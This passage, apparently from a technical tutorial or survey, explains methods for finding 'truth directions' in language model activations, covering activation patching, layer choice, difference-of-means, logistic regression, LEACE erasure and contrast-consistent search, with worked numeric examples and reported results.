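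Researchers who only need true and false statements can avoid much of the trouble by checking which questions the model answers correctly. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question under an ordinary assistant prompt and discarded questions where the model's answers disagreed with the accepted one.

### A checklist for building a dataset

- Ask the model about each fact first, and set aside the ones it gets wrong or answers inconsistently.
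- Make each name or key word about equally common in true and false statements.
- Include the negation or reverse of each statement, and keep both in the same split, so that a memorised pair cannot affect the test.
- Measure the correlation between truth and text probability, and include data in which its sign reverses.
- Train a classifier on the wording alone, and report its score next to the probe's, for transfer as well as for new items of the same type.
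- In deduction tasks, try crude rules such as "answer true if the word appears" before testing a model.
- Add statements about which the model has no information, and see where the probe puts them.

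## Choosing the layer, the token and the prompt

After preparing the statements, a researcher has to choose which layer and token to read activations from, because a direction that separates true from false statements at one layer or token may fail at another. Any text placed before the statement can also change every activation that follows.

### Patching one activation at a time

Marks and Tegmark narrowed the choice with activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. Their prompt starts with two worked examples, one that puts Tokyo in Japan, marked TRUE, and one that puts Hanoi in Poland, marked FALSE. It ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", which the model should complete with FALSE. A second prompt has "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", so the right completion is TRUE. The experiment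 then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save the activation at every layer and token position.
2. Run it on the Chicago prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position. Everything downstream now works from the replacement.
3. Record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE).
4. Repeat for each layer and position.

If the model gives TRUE a probability of 0.1 and FALSE 0.8, the natural logarithm of the first minus that of the second is −2.1. If patching one activation swaps those probabilities, the difference rises to +2.1, so changing that activation was enough to reverse the answer.

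In LLaMA-2-13B, patching had a large effect in three places:

- At the city name, where the activations probably represent the city itself. Patching there amounts to changing "Chicago" to "Toronto".
- At the end of the statement, on its last word and the full stop.
- At the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output step directly to these activations, the top candidates were words like "true" and "TRUE", so the answer was already there.

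Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations at the end of the statement store whether it is true. Patching alone can't establish this. Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that a positive result only shows that an activation carries something that differs between the two prompts. These prompts differ in the city as well as in truth. If the activation at the full stop only carried "Toronto" forward for later layers to compare with "Canada", patching that activation would have the same effect. Marks and Tegmark therefore used patching to decide where to look, and tested what they found there by other means.

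Patching can also miss activations that matter. If the answer TRUE requires two activations to be right at once, copying only one of them into the false run changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also copying from the false run into the true one, which would reveal both. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the results also depend on how researchers measure the effect and alter the prompt. It favours swapping in a similar token, as Marks and Tegmark did.

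### Why researchers read the full stop

The full stop comes late enough to reflect the whole statement, and it may also be a place where models gather information. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) compared altering activations at full stops with altering them at the phrase that expressed a preference. Altering the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of altering the phrase when the rest of the text followed the phrase directly, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens came between them.

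Another advantage of the full stop is that it is the same token in every statement. When Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the last word instead, they sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measured the problem on pairs of sentences that differ only in their last word. With a full stop added, the AUROC at the embeddings was exactly 0.5, as it should be before any layer has processed the statement. Without one, it averaged 0.534 across six models. Leaving out the full stop also reduced the gap between a full probe and a single axis from 0.094 to 0.016, which would have made truth look much closer to one-dimensional than it was.

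The exact punctuation mark seems to matter less. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found that a direction learned at full stops also worked reasonably well at other closing tokens, such as exclamation marks.

But not every model relies on punctuation this much. Marks and Tegmark saw the pattern in LLaMA-2-70B for statements about cities but not for translations. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They set activations to zero, either at the full stops and question marks or everywhere else. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, zeroing the punctuation ruined the answers, while zeroing everything else preserved them. The same was true of one layer out of 24 in a DeepSeek model, and of none in Gemma. A probe might still read truth from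 a full stop that the model hardly uses, but we would learn less from the resulting direction about how the model reaches its answer.

### Choosing a layer by variance

Patching takes a separate run for every layer and position. A cheaper method, which Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, took over from Bürger and others, compares how far apart the true and false activations are with how much each group varies:

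R = (‖μ_true − μ‖² + ‖μ_false − μ‖²) / (variance among true + variance among false)

Here μ_true and μ_false are the average activations of true and false statements at one layer, and μ is the average over all the statements. Suppose each activation were a single number, with true statements at 4 and 6 and false ones at 0 and 2. The averages are 5, 1 and 3, so the top of the fraction is 2² + 2² = 8. Each group has a variance of 1, so R is 4. If the true statements were at 1 and 9 and the false ones at −3 and 5, the averages would stay the same, but each variance would be 16 and R would fall to 0.25.

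The researcher computes R at every layer and picks the layer where it is highest. Bao and colleagues got layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 33 for Llama-3.1-70B, counting from zero. In Llama-2-7B, R peaked only for the translation statements.

However, when Poulis and colleagues computed the ratio R for nine tasks on one model, it peaked at different layers for different tasks, so the choice of layer depends on the statements. R can also be low at a layer where a probe works well, because R counts variation in every dimension, whereas a probe needs separation along only one. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance among plain city statements but only 1% among simple sums, although true and false sums still separated along it.

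### When each kind of truth becomes readable

Poulis and colleagues avoided choosing a layer by training a probe at every one. They studied four instruction-tuned models: Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma with 2 and 9 billion. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

| Task | Example or description | Where a probe can read truth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle layers |
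| Negated fact | The city of Boston is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Two city statements joined by "both … and" | Early to middle layers |
| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
| Count over five cities | The same with a longer list | Late, and less accurately |
| Two counts over six cities | How many are in Germany and how many in Greece | Late, and less accurately |
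| One-step sum | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late |
| Two-step sum | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late |
| Three-step sum | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late |

The false sums were off by at most 10, so the model could not easily reject them. The six factual tasks all depend on knowing where cities are, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

A more likely explanation is that some statements take more work to judge. The model can judge a plain fact by looking it up, but it has to calculate to judge a sum, and other research places calculation in the middle and late layers. The two-city count probably behaves like the easy tasks because the model can check each city separately without counting. Marks and Tegmark saw a milder version of the same pattern in LLaMA-2-13B, where true and false conjunctions separated at later layers than plain statements did.

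A researcher who read only a layer suited to city statements could thus wrongly conclude that the model has no linear representation of whether a sum is correct, since that representation forms in a later layer.

### High scores in early layers

A probe at an early layer can score near-perfectly by tracking something that correlates positively with truth in plain sentences but negatively in negated ones, as the reversed scores on negated statements mentioned earlier show. A high score is therefore not enough reason to choose that layer.

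Poulis and colleagues attribute this to polarity, but polarity alone could not have separated true from false sentences in the training set, because all of them were affirmative. Marks and Tegmark offer a better explanation, which they call "close association". Paris and France are closely associated whether the words between them are "is in" or "is not in". In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions separating true from false were opposite for plain and negated statements in early layers, then at right angles, and finally similar. One would expect this if the model first represents association and later works out truth.

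Comparing a trained model with an untrained one doesn't show whether a probe detects truth or only associations between words. Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained probes at layer 12 on statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 with the real weights. The probes therefore depended on something the model had learned, but that could have been associations between words.

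A better check is to test each layer's probe on negated statements. It also helps to compare the directions from different layers. Poulis and colleagues found that for simple facts, the directions from early layers had little in common, while those from later layers were much more alike. For three-step sums and the longer counts, the direction kept changing from layer to layer.

### Asking the model whether a statement is correct

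Marks and Tegmark asked the model for a verdict in their patching prompt, but they trained their probes on bare statements. Poulis and colleagues tested how much difference a question makes by comparing bare statements with prompts of the form "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:", reading the last token in both cases.

On simple facts, the direction found with the question was nearly at right angles to the one found without it. Differently worded questions, such as whether the statement was true or false, gave directions very similar to each other.

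Including the question also changed the layers at which the probe could detect truth. For one-step and two-step sums, the probe's score jumped at a particular layer when the prompt contained only the statement, but it rose slowly and peaked only in the final layers when the question was included. For simple facts, the score was almost perfect by the middle layers with or without the question.

Probes trained on bare sums did much worse on sums that came with the question, especially at the layers where the truth of bare sums first became readable. For plain and negated facts, the probes failed at a few layers and then recovered. They can recover even if the two directions are nearly at right angles, because true and false activations can differ along both directions at once, and then either one will separate them. A low cosine similarity alone therefore doesn't show that a probe will fail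 under a new prompt.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, adding the question also improved transfer. Probes trained on bare sums did poorly on simple facts, but those trained on sums with the question classified them almost perfectly. No prompt made probes trained on sums work on the harder factual tasks. The benefit differed in the Gemma models, where transfer improved mainly from the harder factual tasks to the simple ones.

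These comparisons are confounded because the bare statement ends in a full stop and the question prompt in a colon. Poulis and colleagues therefore changed the colon after "Answer" to a full stop, and the direction hardly moved. Removing "Answer" altogether moved it much more, bringing it close to the direction for bare statements even though the question was still there.

They also replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or a nonsense string of the same length, and kept "Answer:" at the end. Both changes moved the direction away from the bare one, but less than a real question did, and neither improved transfer. Better transfer seems to require both a question and a cue to answer it.

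This suggests that the improvement may come from the probe detecting the model's upcoming answer rather than the truth of the statement. After "Answer:", the probe reads the position where the model is about to answer, like the end of the prompt in Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment. A correct sum and a correct city statement both call for a "yes" there, so a direction for the upcoming answer would transfer between them. Such a direction would do little to help detect when a model is about to answer falsely. The control experiments do not distinguish this possibility from a more general representation of truth.

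### Sweeping the layers and fixing the prompt

No fixed depth works for every model. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probes did best in the middle layers of every model it tested. But among the fourteen small models in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, the best layer ranged from block 10 of 28 in a Llama model to block 20 of 32 in a Granite model. It is safer to train a probe at every layer and report the results for all of them.

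Choosing the layer after seeing every layer's score inflates the result, because some layer will do well by luck. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* estimated this effect by randomly swapping the labels within 45 pairs of statements and repeating the search over 29 layers. The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in one run out of twenty. The real labels gave 0.938, far above those values, but a score of 0.65 from a similar search would be weak evidence of a truth direction. Researchers should choose the layer on training data and score it on statements that weren't used to choose it.

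Another option is to combine the layers. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on attention outputs at each layer and averaged the scores. This predicted truthfulness better than a single layer chosen on the training data. Learning a separate weight for each layer changed the AUROC by less than 0.01. The average is useful for detection, but it doesn't give researchers a single direction at one layer to steer with or ablate.

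A probe should be used with the same prompt it was trained on, down to the final token. If the prompt has to change, the probe should be retested with the new one. Papers should report the exact prompt along with the layer, since "the truth direction at layer 12" could refer to two nearly perpendicular vectors, depending on whether the model had been asked a question.

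## Computing a direction from labelled examples

Once a researcher has chosen the layer, token and prompt, each statement provides one activation and one label, true or false. Three standard methods compute a direction from these activations and labels. All three can classify statements well, but their directions can differ greatly.

### Three methods

The simplest method is the difference of means, the average true activation minus the average false one:

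d = μ_true − μ_false

Marks and Tegmark call a probe that uses this direction a mass-mean probe. The method has no settings to tune, and it gives equal weight to all statements with the same label, however hard they are to classify.

Logistic regression instead looks for the direction w that gives the correct labels the highest probability. An activation x has the score s = w·x, which is converted to a probability of "true", p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss is −ln p for a true statement and −ln(1 − p) for a false one. A true statement that scores 2.6 has a probability of 0.93 and a loss of 0.07, while one that scores −1 has a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31.

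In the simplest version of training, w starts at zero and changes in small steps. Each step adds every true statement's activation, multiplied by 1 − p, to w and subtracts every false statement's activation, multiplied by p. At the start, p is 0.5 for every statement, so with equal numbers of true and false statements the first step points exactly along the difference of means. After that, statements that the probe classifies correctly and confidently barely change w, so its final value depends mainly on the difficult ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this can separate the groups better than using their averages alone.

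Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1936, corrects the difference of means for how activations vary within each group. Subtract μ_true from every true activation and μ_false from every false one, then compute the covariance matrix Σ of the results. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The corrected direction is

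w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_true − μ_false)

Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons other than truth. Marks and Tegmark explain that this is equivalent to rescaling the space so that the variation within groups is the same in every direction, then using the difference of means.

### Centring, held-out statements and overfitting

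Researchers usually centre the activations first by subtracting their overall average. Suppose true statements average (11, 5) and false ones average (9, 5). The difference of means is (2, 0), and the two averages score 22 and 18 along it, so a probe that treats every positive score as "true" would label nearly everything true. After centring, the averages score 2 and −2. Centring doesn't change the difference of means, because it subtracts the same vector from both.

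If one label is more common, the overall average lies closer to that label's group average. The midpoint between the scores of the two group averages is then a better threshold, and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses it. Subtracting a new dataset's average requires no labels, but it puts the threshold in the right place only if about half of the new statements are true.

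Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%, or on the whole of a different dataset. Anything else estimated from the data, such as the covariance matrix, should also come from the training portion. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) computes the difference of means from the training portion only, and uses a separate validation set to select its trained probes.

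Testing on held-out statements is important because activations often have more dimensions than there are statements. For example, Marks and Tegmark's dataset of negated translations has 354 statements, while activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama have 4,096 dimensions. When dimensions outnumber statements, some direction almost always reproduces the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

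The difference of means has this problem too. If 50 activations are pure noise, with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and 25 of them are labelled true at random, each "true" activation makes up a twenty-fifth of its group's average. This raises its own score by about 4,096/25 ≈ 164, while the rest of its score varies with a standard deviation of only about 18. The probe would therefore classify all 50 training examples correctly but do no better than guessing on new ones.

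Regularisation reduces overfitting in logistic regression by adding a penalty for large weights, usually a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector w. With equal numbers of true and false statements, a very strong penalty makes w point in nearly the same direction as the difference of means.

A more basic problem with the covariance correction is that the covariance matrix may have no inverse. In 4,096 dimensions, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 354 statements are too few to make it invertible. The usual remedy is to add a small number to each diagonal entry. If the number is too small, directions in which the training data happen to vary very little can dominate the result. A very large number gives the difference of means again.

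In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) predicted from a model's activations whether it would follow its system prompt or its user when the two conflicted. To check for overfitting, they shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure. Accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498, so the procedure itself was not creating the apparent signal.

### Why the best classifier can point away from truth

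Marks and Tegmark argue that the best direction for telling true statements from false ones can differ from the direction along which the model represents truth. This happens when a second feature varies independently of truth and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction.

A two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to the activation of a true statement and subtracts it from that of a false one. A second feature, such as whether the statement is about Europe, adds (1.2, 1.6) when present and subtracts it when absent. It is present in half of the true statements and half of the false ones. Noise with variance 1 in every direction spreads the activations around four cluster centres:

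| Statement | Cluster centre | Score on difference of means | Score on corrected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about Europe | (2.2, 1.6) | 4.4 | 1.90 |
| True, not about Europe | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.4 | 0.94 |
| False, about Europe | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.4 | −0.94 |
| False, not about Europe | (−2.2, −1.6) | −4.4 | −1.90 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This points exactly in the direction of truth, because the second feature cancels out in the averages. But a classifier that uses this direction with a threshold at zero misclassifies two of the four centres, because the second feature moves the first coordinate by 1.2 in either direction, while truth moves it by only 1.

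To correct the direction, we need the covariance within each group. The noise contributes 1 to each diagonal entry, and the second feature contributes the products of its coordinates:

Σ = [[1 + 1.2², 1.2 × 1.6], [1.2 × 1.6, 1 + 1.6²]] = [[2.44, 1.92], [1.92, 3.56]]

Multiplying (2, 0) by the inverse of this matrix gives the probe's weights, (1.424, −0.768). Only the second feature affects the second coordinate, so a high value there suggests that the statement is about Europe. The negative second weight subtracts part of the increase that the second feature causes in the first coordinate. The probe classifies all four centres correctly, although it points about 28 degrees away from the truth direction. With noise included, its accuracy is about 80%, compared with 70% for the difference of means.

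Logistic regression behaves similarly. If a direction exists that separates the training data perfectly, unregularised logistic regression approaches the one with the widest gap between the groups. For the four centres without noise, this direction is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the second feature and about 37 degrees from truth.

For steering, (2, 0) works better than the corrected direction. Adding (2, 0) to a false statement about Europe moves it from (0.2, 1.6) to (2.2, 1.6), exactly where the true statements about Europe are. The corrected direction equals (2, 0) − 0.48 × (1.2, 1.6), so adding it changes truth by the same amount but also moves the second feature about a quarter of the way from "about Europe" to "not about Europe".

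It therefore makes sense to classify with the corrected or logistic regression direction and to intervene with the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark used the corrected direction only for held-out statements from the training dataset. They used the plain difference of means on other datasets, where the second features may vary differently. They found that adding the difference of means usually changed a model's answers more than adding the logistic regression direction did.

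Taking the difference of means cancels a second feature only if that feature is equally common among the true and false statements. If three quarters of the true statements and one quarter of the false ones were about Europe, the difference of means would be (3.2, 1.6), about 27 degrees from the truth direction.

The difference of means and the corrected direction are the same when the second feature is at right angles to truth. If that feature added (0, 2) instead, Σ would be [[1, 0], [0, 5]] and the corrected direction would still be (2, 0). Marks and Tegmark also prove that logistic regression finds the corrected direction if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance and the training data are unlimited. Real datasets are finite, so the direction found by logistic regression can differ considerably from the corrected one.

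### Removing truth from the activations

The difference of means is also the direction to remove if one wants to hide truth from linear probes. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear probes can do no better than giving every statement the same score if, and only if, the two groups have the same average activation. ("Better" here means a lower loss, for any convex loss function, such as the one in logistic regression.)

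One half of the proof assumes that both groups have the same average activation. A linear probe's average score over a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so both groups also have the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing every score in a group with that average cannot increase the expected loss. A constant score therefore does at least as well as the probe.

Erasing truth from the activations linearly requires closing the gap between the group averages, which lies along d. Ablating a different direction leaves some of the gap. In the example, ablating the corrected direction would leave the averages 0.95 apart, down from 2.

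Among the linear ways to close the gap, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance they move. With two labels, its formula simplifies to

x′ = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·d)] d

where w is the corrected direction and μ is the overall average. The formula thus combines both directions: it uses w to estimate how much to remove, and removes it along d. In the example, both clusters about Europe move to (0.86, 1.6) and both of the others to (−0.86, −1.6), so nothing about truth remains. The average squared change is 2.40, compared with 3.44 for ablating d in the ordinary way. Researchers also use erasure to count how many dimensions truth takes up.

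A researcher who knows the label of every statement can make a still smaller change. EleutherAI, which helped develop LEACE, shows that when there are equal numbers of true and false statements, the smallest edit subtracts half of d from each true activation and adds half of d to each false one. This reduces the average squared change in the example to 1. However, because the edit depends on the label, it can make the label easier for a non-linear classifier to detect.

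Another blog post from EleutherAI makes a similar case for steering with the difference of means, d. Researchers don't know how the later layers of a model extract truth from an activation, and the model may use a concept that only roughly matches their labels. But any linear predictor of the labels that does better than a constant has a positive dot product with d, so adding d raises its score.

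Other directions lack this guarantee. Suppose the later layers weighted the two coordinates by (1, 2). Adding the difference of means would raise their score by 2, but adding the corrected direction would lower it slightly, by 1.536 − 1.424 = 0.11. The guarantee holds only if the model extracts truth linearly, and it covers the sign of the effect, not its size.

### How the methods compare in practice

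Bao and colleagues tested whether finding a truth direction requires an elaborate probe. They compared four types:

- Difference of means.
- Logistic regression.
- A linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups.
- A small neural network, which can combine many directions non-linearly.

Bao and colleagues trained the probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onward, the differences between probes were negligible. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar, but the results suggest that the choice of model matters more than the choice of probe. They left out a more complex probe from *Truth is Universal*, partly because its outputs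 closely resembled those of the difference of means.

The choice of probe mattered more when probes trained on statements were applied to question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. The SVM classified answers best, and its probabilities matched the actual frequency of correct answers most closely. This closer match probably came partly from an extra step that uses the training data to convert SVM scores into probabilities.

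In January 2026, *How Context Shapes Truth* compared the same four types of probe on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using material ranging from political fact-checks to film plots. Logistic regression and the SVM were the most accurate, and the difference of means did reasonably well. The neural network did worse, probably because it overfitted, since a network of this kind can approximate any linear probe. If it had clearly beaten the linear probes at the same layer, that would have meant that a single direction misses part of the signal.

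The gap between methods can be much larger when the data are more varied. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested conflicts between 41 pairs of instructions, such as whether to answer in JSON or in plain prose. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best accuracy was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the corrected direction. A classifier given only the instructions and prompt styles involved, with no access to the activations, reached 0.80, almost matching the difference of means. A likely reason is that the type of conflict shifted the activations much as the second feature does in the example.

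The directions had little in common. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine similarity between the difference of means and the corrected direction was 0.022, hardly more than expected from two random directions. The similarity between the logistic regression direction and the corrected direction was higher, at 0.296. The corrected direction separated the outcomes best but was poor at changing them. An average of four logistic regression directions, one for each of four conflicts, was much better at changing them. This supports choosing directions for classification and steering separately. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not include the difference of means in that test, so the result does not show that it is the best direction for steering.

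A direction is also easier to interpret if a different sample of statements would give roughly the same one. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split the topics in a dataset into halves, computed a direction from each half and measured how well the two agreed. In English, using last-token activations, agreement was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for logistic regression in one model, and 0.877 and 0.676 in a second. In Yoruba, agreement was poor for both methods, at 0.105 and −0.016 in the first model. The study did not choose layers to suit logistic regression or vary its regularisation, so better settings might narrow the gap between the two methods.

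### Choosing answers with fifty examples

If a difference of means needs no training, how few examples are enough? Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used 50 multiple-choice questions to compute a direction that picks out correct answers:

1. Give the model each question together with one of its candidate answers, and save the activation at the last token, about two thirds of the way through the layers.
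2. Scale every activation to length 1.
3. For each question, subtract the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one.
4. Average these differences over the 50 questions.
5. For a new question, choose the answer whose activation has the highest dot product with the result.

They compared this with choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. The table shows the accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options each:

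| Model | Highest probability | Direction from 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 66.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6% | 59.0% |

The activations clearly contain information that this use of the model's probabilities misses. But this baseline is fairly easy to beat, because the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives.

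A direction computed from 50 TruthfulQA questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on that benchmark from 28.7% to 80.4%. Some of that gain may come from the benchmark's wording, since a direction that only detected negation would also score well.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained logistic regression on the same 200 activations, from 50 questions with four answers each. Its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of that of the difference of means for every model on both benchmarks. Doubling the number of questions to 100 did not change the accuracy for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and slightly lowered it for Gemma-2-2B, from 67.8% to 65.6%. Fifty questions may be enough because each appears with both correct and wrong answers, so subtracting the means cancels whatever the question's topic contributes to the activations.

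The wrong answers were essential. When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the activation for the question alone, rather than for the question with a wrong answer, the resulting direction was more consistent across questions, but accuracy fell to between 26% and 35% for the three smallest models. That direction mostly represented the presence of an answer, whether right or wrong. Even a very consistent difference of means may therefore represent something other than correctness.

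The method is less useful for judging answers one at a time. On ARC-Challenge with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the direction separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's probabilities. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most natural continuation of a text, directions computed from HellaSwag examples did worse than probabilities for two of the three small models.

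The method also failed on answers that a model had written freely. Armstrong and colleagues sampled five answers to each trivia question and used the ARC-Challenge direction to choose between them. The chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers. Always choosing a correct answer when one was available would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the difference between short multiple-choice options and longer, more varied free-form answers, and suggest computing the direction from examples in the same format as the answers it will be used to judge.

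## Finding a direction without labels

The methods described so far all need someone to say which statements are true. People may not be able to do this for hard questions, such as whether a long program contains a subtle flaw. Also, if the people who label the statements share a misconception, the probe may learn what they believe instead of what is true.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed using logic instead of labels. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so the paper's method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that gives them opposite scores. This doesn't require knowing which of the two is true.

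### How contrast-consistent search works

1. Write each yes/no question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version of each pair is true.
2. Save the activation at the last token of both versions.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises a loss that uses no labels.
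5. To answer a new question, average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The third step matters because the most obvious difference within a pair is the last word. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A question whose answer is yes gives the pair (5, 1) and (−5, −1). A question whose answer is no gives (5, −1) and (−5, 1). If both kinds of question are equally common, the averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and subtracting them leaves only the truth coordinate. But if the answer to every question were yes, the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and subtracting them would remove the truth coordinate too.

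The loss for one pair has two terms:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because it is small only if at least one probability is close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
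| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could get a perfect loss by answering 0.5 to everything if the loss had no confidence term, or by calling every statement false if it had no consistency term. The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so the method finds a line but does not determine which end of it means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one, which requires labels. They suggest that conjunctions could, in principle, identify the "true" end without labels.

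Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, common sense and reading comprehension. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly (after adjusting its answers so that half were "yes") and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. They also tried putting questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, they note that examples with correct answers had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have confused it rather than led it to imitate falsehoods. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the model still represented the right answers while imitating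 wrong ones.

### Principal components of paired differences

A simpler method needs no special loss. It normalises the activations in the same way, subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called their first principal component. In the two-coordinate example, the differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so they vary only along the truth coordinate. In the tests by Burns and colleagues, this method reached 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as CCS.

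Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the two methods behave so similarly. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the two versions of a question along some direction. The principal component maximises the average of

(s⁺ − s⁻)² = (s⁺)² + (s⁻)² − 2s⁺s⁻

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term is large and positive when the scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency.

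But a direction can do well on this formula through large scores alone. Scores of 10 and 2 give 64, while scores of 3 and −3 give 36, even though only the second pair disagrees. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a case of this in Llama-2-7B. For city statements read at the full stop, the first principal component was 51% accurate and the second was 97% accurate. Their alternative keeps only the last term, −2s⁺s⁻, which is −40 for the first pair of scores and 18 for the second. It reached 99% accuracy on the same statements.

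The alternative also gives the same direction on every run. CCS starts from random weights, and its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 runs on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

Schouten and Bloem also removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. With only the confidence term, accuracy on five datasets was between 81% and 100%. With only the consistency term, it was between 60% and 70%. When they ruled out the trivial solution of answering 0.5 to everything, accuracy was little better, between 58% and 74%. The confidence term favours directions along which activations vary a lot. Much of CCS's success therefore comes from truth being prominent in these datasets, and less from the logical structure that motivated it.

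### Any yes/no feature satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS loss cannot single out truth. Take any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and define a probe by

p⁺ = h, p⁻ = 1 − h

For "Are cats mammals?", this probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version. For "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", it gives 0 and 1, respectively. Both pairs have a loss of zero, the lowest possible, even though the probe only detects whether a question mentions an animal.

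The theorem guarantees that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added irrelevant features to prompts to see what the methods would find. Their main tests used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, the model read film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", and the prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Every label-free method fell to about 50% accuracy at judging the reviews. Principal components instead separated the prompts by the added word, and so did many CCS runs, some of them perfectly. Logistic regression with labels could still judge the reviews, so the activations contained the right answer.

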